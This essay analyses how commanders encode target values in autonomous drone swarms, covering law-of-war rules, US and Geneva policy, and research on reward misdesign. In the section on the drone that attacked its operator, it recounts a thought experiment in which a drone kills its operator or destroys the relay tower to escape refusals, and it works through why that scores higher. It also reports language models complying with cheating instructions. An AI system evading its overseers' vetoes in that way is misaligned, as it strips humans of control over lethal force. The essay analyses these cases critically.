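The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy has described an attack with almost no encoded limits. He told New Scientist that ten quadcopters flew to the front in 2024 in "Terminator Mode", with no video feed or other link. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, according to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) places the attack near Bakhmut and reports that two Russian soldiers died.

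An order to attack everything is a utility function that gives every object the same positive value. In the running example, the first drone sent to any object would add more value than a second drone sent to another, so the four drones would attack the radar, the launcher, the truck and the clinic. Kokhanovskyy said the drones would kill whatever they found in a "particular area", so the order was limited at least by location. What "everything" meant also depended on what the software could detect, which he did not explain.

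The evidence is weak because it rests on Kokhanovskyy's account alone, given two years after the event. He supplies the technology and spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. He also wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the last stage of an attack. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). If the drones sent back no video, the count of two deaths must have come from another source, which none of these outlets identifies. The test may well have happened as he says, but no one can independently check what orders the drones had.

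### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for a Russian drone that killed three civilians, including the 19-year-old student Tetiana Bubynets, in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026) reports in The New York Times that it was flying towards a petrol station when it hit a wall and exploded. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) says Ukrainian investigators believe that operators sent the drone to the station and that its software was to pick the exact target there, most likely propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a block of flats and exploded near people who were sheltering.

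Investigators found no radio antennas in the wreckage of this and similar drones, and none of the half-dozen drones in the group was transmitting. This is only weak evidence that the drones could recognise targets, since a drone can fly to fixed coordinates without that ability. The onboard Nvidia computer is stronger evidence. It was unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials say they could read the terrain images stored for navigation and the code that determined which objects the drone would attack.

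Even so, the officials who described the code belong to one side in the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones of this kind, but that the article does not show the one that killed the three civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports only that experts "believe" these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. The drone hit a wall, so the point of impact cannot show which object the software had selected, or whether it had selected one yet. The drone therefore probably carried a target rule, but it is much less certain that the software had applied the rule before the crash.

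If the investigators are right, the drone had encoded orders to go to a particular place and look for a type of object. Nobody has reported any limit that protected the people there. Operators seem to have chosen such places deliberately. The city's acting mayor said Russian drones had hit its petrol stations 54 times in 24 days that July. Local air defence officials said the autonomous flights had concentrated on pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, but they did not know why Russia had picked these targets.

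The three people died because of a navigation failure, and an ordinary collateral estimate for the tanks would have missed them, because it leaves out anyone the drone might hit on the way. Suppose a drone has a 30 per cent chance of crashing during its approach, a crash kills three people on average, and a strike on the target itself kills 0.1. The expected number of deaths is

$$0.3 \times 3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.97$$

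or nearly ten times the figure for the target alone. To apply a collateral limit properly in a city, the software would need the route as well as the target, and an honest estimate of how often the drone crashes.

### Values, prices and thresholds

Five systems reportedly carried weapons under target rules loaded before launch. The public knows what kind of rule each system used, but not the numbers in it.

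| Case | How the weapons chose among targets | Where they could attack | How they established what a target was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Horde | Stored priorities; no values public | Inside an engagement zone | Targets or target groups selected by planners |
| Swedish demonstration | Weighted score; no weights public | Unclear, though people drew a map | Confidence threshold before the final approach; no figure public |
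| Swarmer | No ranking reported | In an area the operator marked | Operator approves after identification |
| Bakhmut | Everything they met | In one area | No criteria reported |
| Zaporizhzhia | Probably propane tanks | At a petrol station the operators chose | Trained recognition software; no threshold reported |

None of the five systems has a published penalty for civilian harm or a published collateral damage limit of any kind. Some may have had unpublished ones, since the Golden Horde rules covered where the bombs could not attack as well as where they could, but outsiders cannot tell.

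Secrecy makes military sense. An enemy who knew that a swarm valued launchers at 9 and trucks at 1 would build decoy launchers, and one who knew the confidence threshold could work out how much camouflage was enough. Developers of real weapons presumably have values that somebody chose for a purpose, but they publish only the outline of the formula. Open research does not fill this gap well, because the full formulas it publishes often use made-up values.

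Scaleout reports that its software processes an image in about 30 milliseconds and locates a target to within one or two metres. The released figures don't show how much more weight the software gives a launcher than a command vehicle, or how sure it must be before the drone closes in.

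## What counts as a human decision over a particular attack

Somebody chose the target rules in each of these weapons, even if the rules are not public. Whether that person also decided on the attacks that followed depends on what counts as one attack and what counts as deciding on it.

### Attacks in the law of war

Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The definition sets no limit on an attack's duration, area or number of targets, so one attack in the legal sense may contain several particular attacks, each against a single object.

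Article 57 gives duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the objectives are military, choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and refrain from attacks whose expected harm would be excessive. The article also requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive.

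The article does not specify who must call off the attack. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that this duty binds only people with "the authority and practical possibility" to do so. On that reading, a commander who has lost the link to a swarm does not breach the duty by failing to cancel. But the commander could foresee losing the link, and had a separate duty before launch to choose weapons and tactics carefully. To fulfil that duty, the commander would have to ask in which situations a person would have called off the attack, and whether the software can recognise them.

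Article 57 also requires attackers who can choose between targets offering "a similar military advantage" to pick the one that endangers civilians least. A designer might encode this by treating values within 10 per cent of each other as similar. Suppose a depot has a value of 10 and 0.3 expected deaths, a bridge 9.2 and 0.2, and a bunker 8.5 and 0.1. The rule ranks the bridge above the depot and the bunker above the bridge, because each pair is similar in value and the lower-ranked target would cause more deaths. But it ranks the depot above the bunker, because their values differ by 15 per cent and the depot's is higher. These preferences are circular, so no utility function can represent them. Subtracting a penalty for expected deaths from each target's value avoids the circularity, but will sometimes select the more harmful of two similar targets.

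Lawyers disagree about whether a swarm mission is one attack or many. If it is one attack, the commander who launched it clearly decided upon it. If each strike is a separate attack, someone must have planned or decided upon each one, and launching the swarm may not count as doing so.

Article 57 gives some support to the broader reading, since the plural "objectives" implies that one attack can have several targets. Britain and several other countries also declared that they would judge military advantage from an attack as a whole, not only from its parts. But Article 51 forbids attackers to bombard clearly separate military targets in a town as if they were one, which suggests that they cannot define a single attack as broadly as they please. Article 36, a British disarmament organisation, argued in 2016 that a machine should not move from one attack to the next without a new human legal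 judgement. It was concerned that the meaning of "attack" could otherwise expand until one approval covered a long series of strikes.

Four drones that strike the radar and the launcher within a minute under one plan look like a single attack. A swarm that waits two days and strikes 12 vehicles as they appear does not, because the facts behind the decision to launch may have changed by the last strike. The protocol has no rule for the cases in between.

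Even if a whole mission is one attack, its planners must verify every target as far as feasible. But they may then weigh the expected deaths against the combined value of the mission's targets. If the strike on the launcher endangers nobody and the strike on the truck would probably kill two people, those deaths are harder to justify by the value of the truck alone than by the value of both targets.

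### The American directive

US policy classifies weapons by who selects their targets. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further operator input. This includes systems that an operator can override. A semi-autonomous system is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

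Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this approval, and neither do some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles. A swarm sent out to attack would not normally qualify for these defensive exceptions, so whether it needs approval usually depends on whether it is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous.

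Both kinds of weapon must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. The standard also refers to the use of force in general, not to each use of it. An officer could therefore argue that setting the target values before launch met the standard.

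A weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or get more input from the operator, and a swarm whose communications are jammed can only stop.

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends heavily on how operators select targets in advance. A specific target group must be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, not a type of target. For example, an operator would have to select "the three radars of that battery" rather than "air-defence radars". The Air Force Research Laboratory's description of Golden Horde as semi-autonomous therefore fits this definition only if planners selected particular groups, not classes of target.

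Once an operator has selected the targets, software may rank them, time the attacks and guide the weapons, and the system still counts as semi-autonomous. If people had selected the radar, the launcher and the truck individually, the drones in a swarm could bid for them using any target values without changing that classification.

Just Security describes a case that the definition leaves unclear. A brigade sends a swarm against a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. At 30 kilometres an hour, each tank could by then be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 314 square kilometres. The drones may recognise a tank without being able to tell whether it belonged to the formation. If the area contained 10 tanks from the formation and 5 others, nobody would have selected a third of the tanks that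 the drones could find. Attacking those tanks might still be lawful, but the operator's selection would not cover them.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on how people use it. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, though the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. The same drones could operate as autonomous weapons if a commander stopped requiring that approval.

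The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. The memorandum also calls for annual reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. One of the memorandum's stated aims is to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", a phrase Senator Gallego (2026) quoted in a letter to the defense secretary. Gallego warned that a rushed revision could weaken safeguards against friendly fire and civilian harm.

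The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, though it may have issued one without announcing it. The 2023 definitions are therefore the latest public ones. Just Security had urged the Pentagon to use the revision to explain how tightly an operator must define a target group.

### The Geneva text

Governments have been negotiating over similar wording in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The central question is whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and attacks a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise "human judgement and control" indirectly, before the weapon selects anything. The chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, put this question to delegates in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW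 Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Encoded orders are a form of indirect control.

The *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes a draft of July 2026 that required human judgement and control and listed specific measures for exercising them. The draft also prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires. The ICRC wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and military radars. The radar and the launcher in the running example would qualify. A civilian lorry carrying army supplies would not, because it is a target only while it is used that way, and its use might change before a drone struck it.

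Draft measures discussed at the group's last session included an ability to deactivate a weapon and assurances that only a human could change its target and mission parameters. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to keep both. The restriction on changing parameters would rule out software that revises target values during a mission. It would probably not rule out fixed values, even though drones using them may switch targets as vehicles come and go. A jammed swarm could not receive an order to deactivate, so it would need an onboard mechanism, such as an expiry time, and governments could dispute whether that was enough.

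The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The UN disarmament office, UNODA, lists a revised draft from the day before, and Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The July wording is therefore not a reliable guide to the final text. In den Bosch told a meeting the following week that the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and specifies how people exercise them. His remarks are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript with some errors.

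Human Rights Watch wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control". In the transcripts, both In den Bosch and the Turkish delegate use the phrase "control and human judgment", so the request seems to have failed. The wording matters for encoded orders because a government could argue that a constraint enforced by software counts as control even when no human exercises it.

Governments also read the agreed text differently. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said the text creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia holds that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. Austria wanted the text to become the basis for negotiations on a protocol.

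On 21 November 2026, the 128 countries in the convention agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Some had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). They did not commit to binding rules. Any single country can block an agreement because the convention works by consensus, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. The Geneva talks have therefore not settled whether control exercised before launch is enough.

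### Four things a person may decide

Part of the difficulty is that "deciding on an attack" can mean several things. A commander may decide that the drones should attack a particular object, such as the radar on a certain hill, or anything that fits a description. A commander may also set target values, which are a policy for trading objects off against one another, or let someone else, such as a captain, choose the targets.

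An order by description can be applied to one vehicle at a time. Let $D(x)$ mean that object $x$ fits the description and is inside the permitted area during the permitted time. The rule is then

$$\text{attack } x \text{ if } D(x)$$

A trade-off policy also requires information about everything else in the scene:

$$\text{attack } x \text{ if } x \text{ has a drone in } \arg\max_a U(a, S)$$

Here $a$ is an allocation, $U$ is the utility function, and $S$ lists the targets present and the drones still available. The expression $\arg\max_a$ stands for the allocation with the highest utility. The drones may attack a truck in one scene and spare it in another, although nothing about the truck has changed.

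When a captain has permission to choose a target, a person still examines the facts and decides on a particular object. Permission for software is different because software has no legal duties. The American directive places the duty to act with appropriate care on the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon. A commander can also pass decisions to other people without noticing. For example, a commander who accepts an engineer's default discount for flying time lets the engineer settle part of the trade-off between near and distant targets.

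In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished two kinds of intention, which helps to describe these orders. An intention can concern one occasion, such as fastening a seat belt now, or it can be a general policy, such as fastening it whenever one drives. A driver with this policy doesn't deliberate again on every trip. When they notice that they are about to drive, they form an intention to fasten the belt this time because of the policy. If they may have to jump out quickly, for example, they can make an exception without abandoning the policy.

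Orders by description and trade-off policies are both general policies in Bratman's sense. Usually, the person who holds a policy also recognises when it applies and forms the intention to act on it. In a disconnected swarm, sensors and software replace both steps, so the commander may never have an intention about a particular truck. The commander also has to write any exceptions into the orders before launch, rather than make them when the occasion comes. People disagree about whether adopting the policy amounts to deciding on each attack under it.

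### Sorting the cases

The directive's labels apply to weapon systems, not to single orders, so for each kind of order the table shows the label that would fit a system limited to that kind.

| Order | What the person decided | Label under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| "Strike that radar" | To attack this object | Semi-autonomous |
| "Strike any such radar in this valley within 20 minutes" | To attack anything of this description | Autonomous |
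| A minefield | To attack whatever sets off a mine | None, because the directive excludes mines |
| Target values for a listed radar, launcher and truck | How to trade the objects off | Semi-autonomous |
| "Captain, choose the targets" | Who decides | Depends on the captain's orders |

An order to strike a specific radar is the clearest case of a human decision over a particular attack, because a person chooses the target and the software only has to reach it. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 left more to the software. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could identify and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision and adjust their flight after losing the signal.

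Even an order to strike one particular radar has to be stored in a drone's software as a description of the target. If an engineer encodes the radar as a set of coordinates, the drone will strike whatever is there on impact. If the radar drives away and a bus parks in its place, the drone will hit the bus. Adding the radar's appearance to the description prevents that mistake, but the drone may then attack an identical radar nearby.

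A person can also decide to attack a particular object while misunderstanding what it is. In Minab, officers reportedly chose the coordinates of a building from records that described a military site. They decided to strike that building, but apparently did not intend to strike a school.

"Strike any such radar in this valley within 20 minutes" leaves the number and identity of the targets open. The limits can make it almost equivalent to choosing one object. Suppose scouts have found one radar, and others enter the valley at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that at least one more arrives during the permitted time is

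$$1 - e^{-20/120} \approx 15\%$$

If the order lasted six hours, there would be a 95 per cent chance that the commander had authorised an attack on a radar that was not there when the order was given. The label stays the same in both cases because "any such radar" refers to a type, not a particular group.

A minefield is an old example of an order that specifies targets by description. The person who lays it chooses the place and the fuse, and the fuse determines what sets off the mine. An anti-vehicle mine set to explode under a load of 150 kilograms will destroy a tractor as well as a tank. The 1987 Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I reports a general feeling among experts that an attack occurs whenever a mine directly endangers a person. On that view, laying a minefield can lead to many attacks, months apart, without another human decision.

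Governments responded to this problem partly by regulating how soldiers lay mines. A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires the locations of minefields to be recorded. It also requires anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance to destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines altogether. A swarm can apply a much better description of a target than a pressure fuse can, but its drones go looking for targets, whereas mines stay in an area that soldiers can fence off.

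The swarm also compares targets, which mines do not do. With the values of 10, 9 and 1 for the radar, launcher and truck, the swarm does not attack the truck while all three are present. If the radar drives away before the attack, the first three drones sent to the launcher add 5.4, 2.16 and 0.86 points. A fourth would add only 0.35 there, compared with 0.6 at the truck, so the swarm sends it to the truck.

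The truck's driver is now in danger because the radar's crew decided to leave. While the radar was there, the truck had to be worth more than 3.6 for a drone to attack it, but now any value above about 0.58 is enough. The commander ranked the truck last and may have meant "only if nothing better remains" or "hardly worth a drone". Subtracting 1 point for each drone used would fit the second meaning. Two drones would then attack the launcher and the other two would stay unused.

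It is also unclear whether the attack on the truck is an "unintended engagement", which the directive defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. The commander approved a value for the truck, which suggests that the commander intended to attack it in some circumstances, but may never have considered a scene without the radar. Because planners had listed the truck individually before launch, the swarm would count as semi-autonomous. If the swarm could also attack a truck it found during the flight, it would count as autonomous, even if that truck had the same value and the drones attacked it for the same reason.

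## How well people set the numbers and foresee the attacks

A commander who never pictured the scene without the radar would not have foreseen the attack on the truck. No published experiment appears to have asked officers to predict what a swarm would do with target values the officers had set, so it is hard to tell how common such surprises would be. The closest military evidence is a study of how many civilian deaths officers and scholars would accept. The other experiments, which involve self-driving cars, a simple computer game and rolls of a die, show how people go wrong when they write objectives for software in general.

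### How many deaths officers would accept

In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) surveyed 289 academics from 11 countries who work on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each participant read about two wartime attacks, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small air base. The descriptions made clear that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage. Participants could answer that the attack was allowed only if it endangered no civilians, almost regardless of how many civilians it killed, or up to a number of civilian deaths that they named.

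The numbers are in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), an earlier report on the same experiment.

| Group | Most deaths allowed at the headquarters: median (middle half of answers) | The same at the air base |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
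| American public | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

A quarter of the officers who named a number for the headquarters would accept at most 30 deaths, and another quarter would accept 200 or more. A few answers were so high that the average exceeded 11,000.

The academics and officers understood the principle. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they allowed more deaths for the more valuable target, but they disagreed about how many deaths to allow. Combat experience made no real difference among the officers, nor did academic discipline among the scholars. Israeli officers, however, accepted fewer deaths than American ones, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*.

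Sulitzeanu-Kenan told the institute that the team had hoped experts could supply the coefficient that converts military value into a permitted number of deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he said. A designer who sets a penalty per expected death still has to choose that coefficient. If the headquarters is worth 100 points, a limit of 30 deaths implies a penalty of 3.3 points per death, which is 6.7 times the 0.5 points implied by a limit of 200.

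A gap that wide would change the attack in the earlier example, where each attack on the launcher causes 0.5 expected deaths. The swarm sends two drones to the launcher if the penalty is 2 points per death, and none if it is 13.3.

An experiment with written scenarios may exaggerate the disagreement, because officers in one force share training and rules, and a commander has a staff and lawyers. An earlier study of 331 legal experts, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, also found that their judgements about targeted killings responded to the relevant facts. But people can respond to the facts in the right direction and still start from very different numbers. A later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance at all. The law professor Amichai Cohen would prefer armies to focus on careful procedure before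 an attack and investigation afterwards. Both are worth having, but neither sets the number that a disconnected swarm needs.

### A test from self-driving cars

People who agree on what they want may still write a formula that rewards something else. The best evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as many points as it can. A formula called the reward function awards the points, and the total for a whole trip serves as the trip's utility.

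Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and examined ten of them closely. Nine gave enough detail to calculate how the reward function would score a particular trip. The researchers compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine functions gave the crash a higher score. This can happen when the points for covering distance outweigh the penalty for a collision.

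Their second test asks how much risk of a crash a function would accept. Let $p$ be the chance that a trip succeeds, and let $G$ be the score of an outcome. The function is indifferent between parking and driving when

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

If success scores 100, parking 0 and a crash −400, driving and parking have the same expected score when the probability of success, $p$, is 0.8. A driver who crashes on one trip in five would therefore score as well as one who stays parked. Few engineers would accept that crash rate, but they could easily miss it if they looked only at the penalty of 400.

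Knox and colleagues converted each indifference point into kilometres per crash and compared it with human drivers. Even the strictest of the nine functions allowed a driver to crash about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, and one of the functions was for a racing game, but neither point could explain a difference that large.

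The functions came from research prototypes, and one argument for a low penalty during training is that a car penalized too heavily for crashing may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a low penalty and raise it to its true level as the driving improves. They also asked the papers' authors how they chose their functions. All eight who explained their process had adjusted the numbers by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably.

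### The swarm's indifference point

The same test works for a swarm, with "hold fire" in place of "stay parked". Let $g$ be the gain from a strike, $g_0$ the value of holding fire and $\lambda$ the price of an expected death. The function is indifferent when the expected number of deaths is

$$h^* = \frac{g - g_0}{\lambda}$$

Suppose each death subtracts 10 points and holding fire scores zero. Sending the first drone to the launcher adds 5.4 points, so the software will strike if the expected number of deaths is below 0.54. The drone destroys the launcher only 60 per cent of the time, so this limit is equivalent to 0.9 deaths for every launcher destroyed.

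| Target and value | Expected deaths per strike at the indifference point | Deaths accepted per target destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, 10 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Launcher, 9 | 0.54 | 0.9 |
| Truck, 1 | 0.06 | 0.1 |

In words, under this function one civilian death is acceptable for every ten supply trucks destroyed. A commander can approve or reject that statement without knowing the mathematics.

The indifference point also depends on the value the designer assigns to a drone that does not attack. If each recovered drone is worth 1 point, the software strikes the launcher only when expected deaths are below 0.44. If the designer instead subtracts 2 points for bringing a live warhead back to friendly troops, the limit rises to 0.74. A penalty meant to protect soldiers at the launch site would make the swarm accept over a third more harm to civilians near the launcher than it would with no penalty.

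Knox and colleagues could compare their results with accident statistics, but collateral harm has no similar benchmark, given how widely the officers' answers varied. The test is therefore most useful for catching large errors. If somebody multiplies all the target values by ten but forgets to do the same to the penalty per death, the figure for the launcher rises from 0.9 deaths to 9, which a commander would probably notice.

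### A game with four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people write reward functions for a very simple game. All had training in reinforcement learning, and more than half were doctoral students. In the game, a character moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The goal is for it to spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The participants chose just four numbers: the points per step for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither.

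Participants could have described the task exactly by giving one point for every step without hunger and zero otherwise, but 53 per cent submitted a function that failed in at least one layout of the grid. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and thirst was worse than hunger. The participant's numbers followed that order, with 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, so the character's best strategy was to stay at the water and drink for ever.

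Most participants (83 per cent) judged how good each situation was by itself, and only 30 per cent mentioned that points add up over time. An officer who types 10, 9 and 8 only to show a ranking makes a similar mistake, because the auction treats the numbers as amounts. Repeated rewards could also distort a swarm's choices. If a designer gives a drone 0.2 points for each minute it watches a suspected launcher, half an hour of watching earns 6 points, as much as the first attack on the radar.

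A military staff would have more time than the hour the participants had. But it would also have to set far more than four numbers, for a situation much harder to picture than a grid with two corners that matter.

### Rules, examples and goals

People may also foresee what a machine will do and prefer not to state it explicitly. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a dice game unrelated to war. Participants privately saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could cheat by reporting higher numbers.

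When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. Others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways. Among those who wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if it is a 2, report a 2", about 75 per cent asked for honest reports. Among those who chose a set of examples to train the machine, about 50 per cent picked the honest set. The rest set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. The figures were similar in a second experiment, in which people could choose whether to use the machine.

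The result probably does not come from ignorance of what the machine would learn, because a separate group looked at the sets of examples and its most common prediction for each set was correct. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to cheat when they do not have to put the cheating into words.

A utility function is more like the dial than the list of rules. An officer might hesitate to write "attack the truck and its driver" but still raise the truck's value from 3.5 to 3.7, which has the same effect in the running example. Whether officers would behave this way is unknown. The participants cheated to earn themselves a few cents, while officers answer to superiors and courts and don't profit from a strike.

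Research on delegation is also mixed. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegating to software made people more cooperative in a game about avoiding a shared loss. It also describes an experiment in which people choosing someone to divide money for them tended to pick whoever would give the least away. Delegating to a person can therefore have a similar effect to delegating to a machine.

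### The drone that attacked its operator

In 2023, a story spread around the world about a simulation that never took place, in which an American drone turned on its operator. The story came from a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, at a conference in Britain, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*.

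According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Hamilton described a drone whose task was to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a person giving final permission. In his account, training had taught the drone to prioritise destroying the sites, so it attacked the operator who kept refusing permission. After further training not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the refusals. Hamilton soon said that he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment from outside the military. According to the defence news site TWZ, he said the Air Force had never tested an armed AI in this way, "real or simulated".

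The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved, although Hamilton considered the outcome plausible. The arithmetic behind it is sound. Suppose each of ten sites is worth 10 points and the operator forbids four of the attacks. A drone that obeys scores 60. If it may attack whenever it receives no refusal, it can score 100 by destroying the tower, and a penalty for harming the operator would not prevent this. Destroying the tower would leave it with a score of 0 if it needed permission before each attack.

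The scenario also requires software that can choose any action. In an auction, drones bid only on listed tasks, and nobody would list the friendly tower as a target. Target values in an auction are much more likely to cause an ordinary mistake, such as sending a drone to a truck the commander didn't think worth attacking.

### Spoken orders turned into plans

Some new systems let a commander give orders in ordinary language and have software set the numbers. In February 2026, Scout AI (2026), a Californian company, showed a system called Fury directing a ground vehicle and several drones. The commander states an objective, and Fury turns it into a plan and submits it for approval. Fury then assigns each vehicle a task and adjusts the plan as the situation changes. In the demonstration, the drones destroyed their target on "simple verbal orders", according to New Atlas' *Fury platform brings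 agentic AI to battlefield drones*. Most of the public information about how the system works comes from the company.

Ordinary language can express some things better than a number can. "Leave the truck alone unless nothing else is left" conveys more of the commander's wishes than assigning the truck a value of 1. But the software still has to interpret the sentence. If three drones are already on their way to the last launcher, the software must determine whether that launcher counts as something left, and the commander may never learn that the question came up.

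In the running example, many different values for the truck produce the same plan while the radar is there, so a commander who approves the plan has not chosen among them. Those values can lead to different attacks once the radar leaves and the software adjusts the plan. Scout AI keeps a person supervising throughout the mission, and that person could make a correction as long as the link holds.

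A human subordinate who receives a bad order may also refuse it. Köbis and colleagues later had people write plain-language instructions for human and machine agents. When the instructions called for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused, although they would have earned more by complying. GPT-4 and three other language models overwhelmingly complied. Prohibitions that named the particular kind of cheating reduced it most, but usually did not stop it completely. The best models of 2026 are newer than these and may refuse more often.

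Buyers could test for such failures before trusting software with an order. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) has language models choose strikes in simulated conflicts and counts how often they select purely civilian targets. Selecting even one conflicts with the duty to distinguish civilians from military objectives. The paper separately counts attacks on objects with both civilian and military uses, because those attacks may be lawful but need careful assessment of the expected harm.

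### Simulation, sensitivity analysis and previews

Simulation before launch lets a commander see some of the attacks a function would produce, but how much it helps depends on which scenes the staff simulate. In the game that Booth and colleagues studied, 25 of the 30 functions worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. Anyone who tested only the easier layout would have approved at least 11 functions that failed in the harder one.

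Test scenes chosen to expose faults can be more useful to designers than scenes chosen for difficulty. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes software that picks scenes likely to expose a fault in a driving function. Designers found good functions faster with these scenes than with random scenes or scenes that a rule of thumb rated difficult. In one case, the self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars, which revealed the fault. The designers in this experiment were simulated, so it did not show whether people would use the scenes equally well.

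The running example is small enough to simulate completely. The radar, launcher and truck can each be present or absent, and one to four drones may still be flying, which makes 28 scenes with at least one target. The truck appears in 16 of them. With values of 10, 9 and 1, the swarm attacks the truck in six scenes, but never when all three targets are present. A commander could look through all 28 scenes in a few minutes. With 20 vehicles, there are more than a million combinations, so somebody has to choose which ones to show the commander.

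A sensitivity analysis varies the numbers and records when the plan changes. In the running example, it would show that a small error in the truck's value does no harm when that value is 1, but may put the driver under attack when it is 3.5. But changing one number at a time can miss combinations that change the plan. Neither raising the truck's value from 1 to 2 nor raising each drone's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8 makes a difference by itself, but if both change, the swarm attacks the truck.

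The sensitivity analysis should also cover settings that engineers regard as technical. Booth and colleagues ran 5,196 reward functions through the same learning software with two different discount factors, which determine how much future rewards count. The ranking of the functions under one setting was almost unrelated to the ranking under the other. This is good evidence that such settings matter, but it doesn't show that officers who see a sensitivity analysis will set better values. The effect may also be smaller in an auction, where values work differently from rewards in a learning program.

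The third remedy is to show the commander sample allocations and ask which are better. Suppose the commander ranks four plans as follows, and the staff compare that ranking with the scores.

| Drones sent to radar, launcher, truck | Commander's ranking | Score at values 10, 9, 1 | Score at values 10, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | First | 14.76 | 11.16 |
| 2, 2, 0 | Second | 15.96 | 10.92 |
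| 2, 1, 1 | Third | 14.40 | 10.80 |
| 3, 0, 1 | Fourth | 9.96 | 9.96 |

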